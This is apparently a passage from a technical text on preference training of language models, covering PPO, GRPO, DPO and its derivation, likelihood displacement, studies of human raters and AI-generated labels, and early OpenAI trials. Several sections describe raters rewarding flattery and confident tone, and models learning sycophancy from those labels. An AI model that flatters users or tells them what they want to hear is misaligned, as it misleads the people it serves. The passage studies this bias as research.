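Here $A_i$ is the advantage of the $i$-th answer, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is a direction of change in the parameters that makes that answer more likely. The program repeats the step over many batches of prompts.

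The baseline matters because the scores have no natural zero. If the reward model added 100 to every score for this prompt, a program without a baseline would raise the probability of whatever answer the policy had just written, good or bad. The errors would cancel over enough samples, but training would be slow and erratic.

The penalty also determines where training stops. Once the policy writes A 43% of the time, the penalised score of A at $\beta = 1$ is $1.1 - \log(0.43/0.20)$, or 0.34. The penalised score of B is $0 - \log(0.57/0.80)$, also 0.34. Every sample's penalised score now equals the baseline, so all advantages are zero and the policy stops changing.

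### PPO and GRPO

The update above makes all the tokens in an answer more likely or less likely together. If B's only error is naming Al Gore, the program still makes every token of B less likely, and it needs many samples to distinguish the wrong name from the harmless words around it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most early RLHF projects used, deals with this by training another copy of the language model, called the value model, to predict the final score at each token. A good value model would predict a decent score for answer B until the name "Al Gore" appears. Its prediction would then drop, so the name would get most of the negative advantage.

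PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Generating answers is expensive, so developers usually take between one and four updates from each batch, according to Lambert. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

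$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The clip function keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the old probability was 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the objective further when the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. This limit resets with each batch, whereas the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

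PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, name the cost of the value model as the reason for a family of methods that do without it. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

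$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

For the four answers in the example, the standard deviation is 0.48, so A has an advantage of 1.73 and each B has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO can give different tokens different advantages. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, but it usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the score.

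Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how consistently raters preferred A. If A led by 0.011 instead of 1.1, GRPO would compute identical advantages. The division also shifts the balance with the KL penalty, and training no longer settles at exactly the 43% that the formula gives. Lambert describes the effect of the division as a bias towards questions on which the answers barely differ. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, but it gives less weight to hard problems that only one or two samples solve.

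PPO and GRPO stop learning from a token when its ratio passes the clipping limit, so in long answers they can fail to learn from a rare but important reasoning step. Two later methods address this. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO limits each token's weight but still learns from every token. Many developers who train on verifiable rewards also turn off the KL penalty. This is easier to justify when the rewards come from a program that checks answers than from a reward model, which makes more mistakes on answers unlike its training data.

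### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it needs no reinforcement learning. The current model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers run ordinary instruction tuning on the highest-scoring answers. According to Lambert, successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. Meta's Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's WebGPT both used the method. Best-of-N sampling generates and scores answers in the same way, but does so when someone uses the model, and gives the user the top answer without training on it.

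In the two-answer example, four samples include at least one A 59% of the time. A model that learned to imitate the winners perfectly would therefore write A 59% of the time, about what the KL formula gives at $\beta = 0.63$. With sixteen samples the figure is 97%. The number of samples controls how strongly the model favours A, as $\beta$ does in the KL formula, but the size of the score gap has no effect, because A wins whether it scores 0.01 or 1.1 higher.

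Developers using rejection sampling can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so in theory, it is better to choose within each prompt. Rejection sampling also discards the losing answers, which show what to avoid. That information was one of the main reasons for collecting comparisons.

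### Deriving DPO

Reinforcement learning begins with a score and searches for the policy that suits it. Rafailov and colleagues reversed the direction and asked which score a given policy would be the best response to. Taking the logarithm of the solution gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x).$$

Solving for the score,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

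The last term still contains the impossible sum. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers. It cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The final step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, as in fitting a reward model:

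$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big) \;\text{ for } i = c, r.$$

The example confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes A with probability 0.43 and B with probability 0.57. A's probability has been multiplied by 2.14, whose logarithm is 0.76, and B's by 0.71, whose logarithm is −0.34. The logarithms differ by 1.1, which is the gap between the reward model's scores. Anyone who has the two language models can thus recover the score gap without using the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy implies the same preferences as any given set of scores, so the substitution does not limit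 which preferences can be represented.

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair does during training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)\,(g_c - g_r)\big].$$

Here $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the scores that the policy's probability ratios imply for the chosen and rejected answers, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the directions in parameter space that make each answer more likely. Each pair pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder when the implied scores rank the pair wrongly. If three in four raters choose A, the pushes cancel out when A's implied score is 1.1 higher, as they do for a reward model, and training stops at the same policy as RLHF. In the original experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

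DPO needs neither a reward model nor new answers during training:

| Method | Models it needs | Answers it learns from | What decides the direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | New ones from the policy | Score compared with the value model's prediction |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward | New ones, in groups | Score compared with the rest of the group |
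| Rejection sampling | Policy, reward | One large batch from the policy | Imitation of the highest-scoring answers |
| DPO | Policy, reference | A fixed set of pairs | Chosen answer against rejected answer |

Developers can even compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which, by Lambert's estimate, halves the peak memory.

### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so it does not constrain either score alone. Suppose that training cuts the probability of A, the better answer, from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of B from 0.80 to 0.13. A has halved and B has fallen to about a sixth, so the ratio of A to B has tripled. The gap in implied scores is $\log 3$, or 1.1, and the loss is the same as for the correct policy, even though A is now less likely than before training. The other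 0.77 of the probability has gone to answers that no rater has seen.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). Lambert gives a practical example from a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the chosen answer's probability drifts down while its lead over the rejected answer widens.

The derivation is sound, but it assumes that the fit determines the whole policy, and a set of pairs constrains only the answers that appear in it. In RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage shifting probability to unseen answers, because the training program computes the penalty on answers that the policy has just written. If the reference model gave the unseen answers a combined probability of 0.001, moving 0.77 of the probability to them would incur a penalty of about 6.6 on each one at $\beta = 1$. The reward model would have to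 score them far above A for training to favour the shift.

A fall in the chosen answer's probability can be desirable, for example when both answers in a pair are false. The danger is greatest when the chosen answer is good and the probability it loses shifts to worse answers. Lambert writes that the practical effect of this displacement is not well known, though he considers it one possible reason why methods that generate new answers can outperform plain DPO. Variants such as Cal-DPO and AlphaPO change the loss to try to reduce displacement.

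Other variants address different weaknesses:

- Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log-ratios, because under DPO the gap grows without limit when raters always agree.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers that someone has labelled good or bad, and treats the two kinds asymmetrically, after the psychologists' finding that losses weigh more than gains.
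- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token so that length counts for less, and requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin.

Lambert regards the choice among such algorithms as far less important than the base model and the data.

### When RLHF and DPO agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of scores, training must find the exact optimum at every stage, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy. Both methods then look for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. RLHF expresses those scores as a reward model and then converts them into a policy, while DPO expresses them as a policy from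 the start, but this difference in notation does not change which scores maximise that probability.

The result holds for any number of pairs, however well or badly they cover the possible answers. It also implies that the policy learns nothing extra from the new answers it generates during reinforcement learning, because the reward model that labels them was trained only on the original pairs, so the labels add no new human judgement. If anything, using a reward model can lose information.

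Practice is further from meeting the conditions than it first appears. The reward model and the policy usually start from the same instruction-tuned model, but they assign scores differently. A reward model scores the whole answer at once, whereas the score implied by a policy is a sum of contributions from individual tokens, each fixed before the next token appears.

### When they part

One reason the methods give different results is that the language model may be unable to represent the ideal policy, so each method can only approximate it. Swamy and colleagues show that reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence from the learner's policy to the ideal one, averaged over the learner's own answers, so errors matter most on answers the policy often gives. DPO fits the recorded pairs, so errors matter most on answers like those in the data. A policy can therefore fit the pairs well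 but do badly on its own typical answers, which are the ones users see.

Another reason is that DPO and IPO need data with wider coverage. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that these methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers of every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. The difference comes from the scores that each method can assign to unseen text. If a reward model's scores all lie between 0 and 1.1 and $\beta$ is 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ can at most triple the probability of any answer, so an unseen answer with a probability of 0.001 can reach only 0.003. The score implied by a DPO policy has no such limit, which is how 0.77 of the probability could move to unseen answers in the earlier example. This does not contradict the equivalence proof, because a reward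 model with bounded scores and a policy with unbounded ones do not represent the same set of scores.

Fresh answers from the current policy can partly fix this weakness. HyPO keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs but measures the KL penalty on new answers. Iterative and online versions of DPO go further and build new pairs from the current policy's answers during training. Researchers still disagree about how much the source of the answers matters. The Tülu 3 team found that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead paired chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model with rejected answers from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than which model produced them.

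Swamy and colleagues doubted that coverage or fresh answers could explain the whole difference, and tested the explanations one by one. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. To keep everything else equal, they used the same DPO loss, optimiser and settings for the offline and online versions and, in the direct comparison, the same number of training steps. The offline version learned from the human-labelled pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human labels ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair. The online version still won, with GPT-4o as the judge.

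Several explanations fitted the results poorly. Both versions had the same form of KL control, so a failure of that control could not explain the whole gap. If extra samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of examples barely improved the summaries. Reward models might also make better use of varied data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs from a single model. A round of online training still improved on the DPO policy.

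The remaining explanation is that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. The paper illustrates this with a maze. To learn to judge routes, a model needs comparisons in which routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall are preferred to routes that don't, but to learn to walk the maze, it needs comparisons that show the right direction in every cell. By the same reasoning, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies and can settle on one that fits the preference pairs for complicated and accidental reasons.

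Two of the measurements support this explanation. Trained on the same data, standard reward models predicted held-out human choices better than models whose score had to be a sum over tokens, and the scores implied by DPO did worst. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of $N$ summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear gain, as one would expect if judging summaries is simple. But the evidence is indirect and comes from small models and mostly one kind of writing. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

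If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of a separate reward model should be large where a good answer is hard to produce but easy to recognise, and small where judging takes as much skill as writing. Their argument also assumes that the comparisons follow one consistent rule. They concede that the Bradley–Terry assumption is unreasonable when the data combine the choices of many raters, as large datasets must.

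## Studies of the raters and their labels

RLHF and DPO both learn from raters' recorded choices, and neither can add human judgement that those choices do not contain. The quality of the choices depends on who the raters are, what sways them and how developers collect the choices.

### How a preference pair is made

Developers usually buy comparisons from companies such as Scale AI, which organise large numbers of raters. Buyer and seller first agree on written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents that cover priorities and unusual cases. OpenAI published the instructions it wrote for InstructGPT. A label therefore reflects the developer's policy as well as the rater's taste. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values.

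In the interface that Anthropic used for its early work on Claude, a rater talked to the model and picked the better of two replies. The rater could also write notes and rate the whole conversation. If raters choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply, so one conversation yields several pairs of replies. Because the same person writes the requests and judges the answers, Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, worries that this setup rewards flattery. Someone who has just revealed an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it.

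Anthropic's scale had eight points, running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. For training, the developers reduced the eight points to two. In the example about the president in 2006, one rater might mark 1 because they consider the wrong name in answer B a serious fault, and another might mark 4 because A seems only slightly better. Both marks become the same record, with A chosen and B rejected. This discards the strength of the preference, which could have helped reveal cases where a minority cares much more than the majority.

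Developers usually want raters to compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so they cannot buy all their comparisons in advance. Lambert outlines what he considers a small contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks, with a new batch of data every week. The buyer and seller use the first weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

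A human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that they never used in a final model. Developers also publish little of their preference data, and according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Most research on raters therefore uses academic datasets, whose raters may work under different instructions from those in industry.

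### How often raters agree

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4 and compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three students. The students judged the same 400 pairs and could declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another at similar rates. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time.

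Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that raters must choose one of two answers, and a share $p$ of them prefers the more popular one. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If $a$ is 60% for every pair, $p$ is about 72%, so a reward model that always identified the more popular answer would match a new rater's label about 72% of the time. The limit is lower if some pairs are much easier than others. For example, raters who are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest also agree 60% of the time, but no model could match more than $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%, of their labels. These limits apply only roughly to the UltraFeedback test because the students could also choose a tie.

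A score of 70% on held-out labels may therefore be close to the best possible. The limit applies to the test score, and with enough comparisons the reward model can still learn that 72% of people prefer A. Testing against the majority vote of three raters raises the limit, from 72% to 81% if all pairs are equally hard.

Agreement between raters depends on what they have to judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in models' answers. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals to answer but 0.64 for factual errors, which take far more effort to check.

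People also disagree with themselves. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, scored each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The model a person scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, although the scores and ranking referred to the same conversations. So part of the disagreement between raters is inconsistency within each rater, which repeated labels can average out. A vote of three, as in the UltraFeedback test, can remove both lapses and lasting differences in taste from the labels, and a developer cannot tell from the result which of the two it has removed.

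### Who the raters are

The 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early public dataset, came from only 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. The dataset does not identify who made which choice, so nobody can check whether another group would have chosen differently.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed to make such checks possible. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant first answered a survey and described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any topic they chose, two on something connected with their values and two on something controversial.

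In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The researchers gave no guidance on what makes a good answer because they wanted participants' own preferences rather than a company's policy.

The models' ranking changed depending on who rated them. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the US, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random draws of 100 people also reshuffled the ten best models. Different groups also talk about different things, but subject matter does not explain all the variation. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does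 God exist?", and preferences still differed among people who asked the same question.

No model suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one model for the whole country. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that the population as a whole rated more highly, but non-white participants fared worse under those choices.

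PRISM's raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Two newer datasets are much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Community Alignment, for which raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India earned $28 to $90 an hour. Its size and languages compare with those of the earlier datasets as follows:

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median comparisons per rater | Comparisons not in English |
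|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | 66% |

In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure their disagreement directly. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, giving reasons that a preference pair alone doesn't record.

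The other large dataset, HUMAINE, holds 174,000 votes on 33 models and includes each voter's age, ethnicity, country and politics, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that age divided voters more than ethnicity or political affiliation did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better with older people. Voters aged 18 to 34 chose a tie 9.7% of the time, and those aged 55 and over did so 12.5% of the time. A developer who balanced its raters by ethnicity and politics but hired mainly young people would therefore miss the largest of these differences.

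### Choices that raters never see

Even a perfectly balanced group of raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model always writes secular replies, raters who want a religious one cannot express that preference through their choices.

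To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had written some of these answers to reflect opposing values, such as religious or traditional values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

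Sampling more answers helped little. On average, 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included at least one answer with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They then used the PRISM prompts to try to train models towards each set of values. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted the target values, so all the labels came from one judge applying one clear rule. The fine-tuned models beat the originals little more often than chance when the answers were ordinary samples, but about 70 to 90% of the time when the answers were deliberately varied. GPT-4o also scored the results, which makes the absolute figures less reliable, but it did so in both conditions. The failure with ordinary samples must therefore have come from the answers available to choose from, and better raters would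 not have fixed it.

### How much the differences matter

Two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants for PRISM-X. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92% agreed that their 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half edited their descriptions, and most edits were small.

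The researchers used the PRISM ratings to train one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's preferences together and another that also adapted to each person. Participants rated conversations with the personalised version only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale. So although people rank models differently, most people may want many of the same things from an answer. The test may also understate the value of personalisation, because the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, which is very little data for learning someone's taste.

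### What raters reward besides quality

Even when raters agree, their preferences can be a bad guide. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and distortions of the information in the request lowered it much less.

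The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one fault separately from another. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers judged it less factual, even though the truth of its claims did not depend on the prompt. They may have formed a poor impression of the answer and then looked for errors to support it.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which alone would not prove much because good answers may simply sound more confident. The result on missed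 errors is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the tone on purpose, though it depends on their own checks being accurate.

Raters' preferences also vary with a reply's layout and length. In PRISM, longer replies, numbered lists and a closing question were associated with higher scores, and line breaks and refusals with lower ones. Together, the features tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but Kirk and colleagues had asked the models to keep replies to 50 words, which limited the effect length could have. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it.

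Extra length can also carry useful content. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score the PRISM-X conversations for several traits on a scale of 1 to 10. At equal length, each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. The increase was 2.3 points for flattery and excessive agreement, and 1.1 points for behaving like a friend. Committing to clear positions made no difference. The results are mixed for preference training, because raters most strongly favoured useful content but also rewarded qualities that may not serve them well. These are correlations, and the researchers did not vary the traits separately.

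Other influences come from the procedure itself. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, describes how people who see a single text may rate it too highly because they fail to think of better alternatives. Comparisons reduce that problem, at least when the other text is better.

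People's general statements about what they value are a poor guide to their choices. In the PRISM survey, participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, but these scores correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies. In PRISM-X, the model people said they preferred was the one they spoke to first, or engaged with most, in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance among four models. Asking raters a different question might therefore have produced different labels.

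### From the labels to the trained model

Hosking and colleagues describe their analysis as limited to annotation. The same caution applies to most research on raters, because a flaw in the labels does not necessarily appear in a model trained on them.

Random errors do little harm. If 90% of raters prefer response A to response B, but each records the wrong choice one time in five, the recorded share for A falls to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over B falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still has the higher score. Developers can make up for the smaller gap during tuning by roughly halving the KL penalty $\beta$. The main drawback is that they need more comparisons.

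Errors that raters share are more dangerous. If a confident tone keeps most raters from noticing a false claim, additional labels only reinforce the reward model's higher score for the false answer. Developers can still remove suspect pairs or correct for a known bias during training. Lambert considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

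A comparison by Hosking and colleagues suggests that training on similar human preferences can affect models differently. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Both had learned from human preferences, but only Llama 2 had gone through RLHF on its own answers. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and the models differed in too many other ways for it to identify the cause.

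Precautions taken while collecting ratings can also fail. Kirk and colleagues trained models on PRISM's ratings, and these models wrote longer first replies than the original model, despite PRISM's 50-word limit. Only experiments on the trained models can show whether they learned a particular preference from the raters.

### Labels from language models

The first well-documented large-scale use of AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the rater, is Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022 and still uses for Claude. By Lambert's account, it works as follows:

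1. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "Is the answer truthful?" and "Is the answer encouraging violence?"
2. A language model answers a prompt. It then receives one of the principles, criticises its own answer in that light and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the prompt and the final version become an example for instruction tuning.
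3. For the preference stage, a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and principles from the constitution. It chooses the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely.
4. Developers train a reward model on these choices and continue with reinforcement learning as usual.

In the early version of step 3, a program added the words "The answer is:" and compared the feedback model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token. Today the feedback model more often writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Given the two answers about the president in 2006 and the principle about truthfulness, it should choose A if it has learned who ran in 2004.

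In step 3, people therefore contribute a set of general rules instead of thousands of separate judgements. The rules are easier to read and revise, but nobody checks how the feedback model applies them to each pair unless developers take samples.

UltraFeedback applied AI feedback to general helpfulness. Developers typically paired the answer that GPT-4 scored highest with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent dataset of its kind and credits it with starting DPO's rise. The dataset's weakness is that its answers come from a mixture of models other than the one being trained.

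Developers can create some preference pairs without a judge. To teach a model to follow precise instructions, a developer can ask for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then ask again without that condition. The first poem becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, and both are paired with the prompt that includes the condition. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes cruder rules, such as assuming that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. Such rules take little effort to apply, but they are often wrong about individual pairs, so developers have to filter the results.

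### Human labels against AI labels

AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a label from a leading model costs less than a cent, so 500,000 labels would cost under $5,000, while the same number from people would cost $500,000 or more. The lower cost made it possible for many researchers who could not afford human data to experiment with preference training.

Early tests of quality were also favourable. Lee and colleagues compared training on AI-generated labels, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with RLHF on summaries and dialogue. According to Jiang and colleagues, the comparison showed that AI feedback could match or surpass human feedback, although it was more prone to hallucination and to problems with coherence and grammar. The UltraFeedback figures partly support this, since GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they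 agreed with one another. Judges have improved greatly since 2023, but disagreement among raters still limits how closely any judge can match them.

AI labels are much less accurate at predicting what a particular person wants. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's background, values and written preferences, and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. GPT-4o named the person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself in their role. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own scores matched their rankings 68.8% of the time.

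The errors largely cancelled out across participants, and the simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with real users' scores. But a high correlation is easy to reach with only four models, and the version that was given real conversations put the best two in the wrong order. The simulated users also discussed different topics from real people and more strongly favoured answers in certain positions on the screen. AI labels may therefore reproduce an average preference well enough but lose the variety that PRISM and Community Alignment were built to record.

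Lambert describes human labels as noisy with little bias and AI labels as consistent but more biased. This difference matters because more data reduces noise but reinforces a bias that every label shares. Language models also tend to rate their own writing more highly, so a model that supplies the labels and later judges the results may favour its own habits at both stages. Lambert's contrast is only a rule of thumb, because human raters also share biases, such as trusting a confident tone.

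Lambert finds many academic studies in which models trained on AI labels instead of human ones still scored well. Much of the early work tested only chat. Later studies tested a wider range of tasks and got the best results when they sent difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model. In industry, developers often treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage. Nvidia, which publishes more about its methods than most, combines human preferences from Scale AI with feedback from language models.

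Companies with access to excellent AI judges still buy human labels, which is some evidence that those labels add value. This is weaker evidence than a published comparison, since a company may keep buying data out of caution or because its rivals do. Human labels may give developers finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. They may also add value because AI labels work best where the judge is already more reliable than a person, and the leading laboratories are training models for tasks at the limit of what any existing judge can assess.

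Both sides may therefore be right about the models they train. A university group tuning a small model can use labels from a much stronger one, but a laboratory building the strongest model has no better model to supply them. Lambert knows of no study focused on the best balance of human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks.

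## Trials in which people compared models with and without it

Much of preference training's reputation still rests on four trials that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022, though the models they tested are long obsolete. Raters compared answers from models that had gone through the preference stage with answers from models that had not. A win over a model that had already had instruction tuning is stronger evidence for the method than a win over a base model, which is easier to beat.

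### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy tone or with vivid description. Raters from Scale AI chose the best of four continuations at a time, and 5,000 such choices were enough to tune the model. In a test on 1,024 passages, the tuned model beat the untuned one 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for vivid ones. For happy continuations, it also beat a model tuned to score well on an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time, so human choices worked better than a ready-made measure of the same quality.

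Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles, and updated the reward model as the language model improved. Three raters then judged each summary, and the majority decided. The preference-trained model won these shares of its comparisons:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without tuning | 96% | 91% |
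| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| A model trained on imitation, then on preferences | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A small model from 2019 learned to summarise mostly by copying, so it did not really write better summaries than people. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. The copying was selective. The model reproduced the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts, but did so for only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "so".

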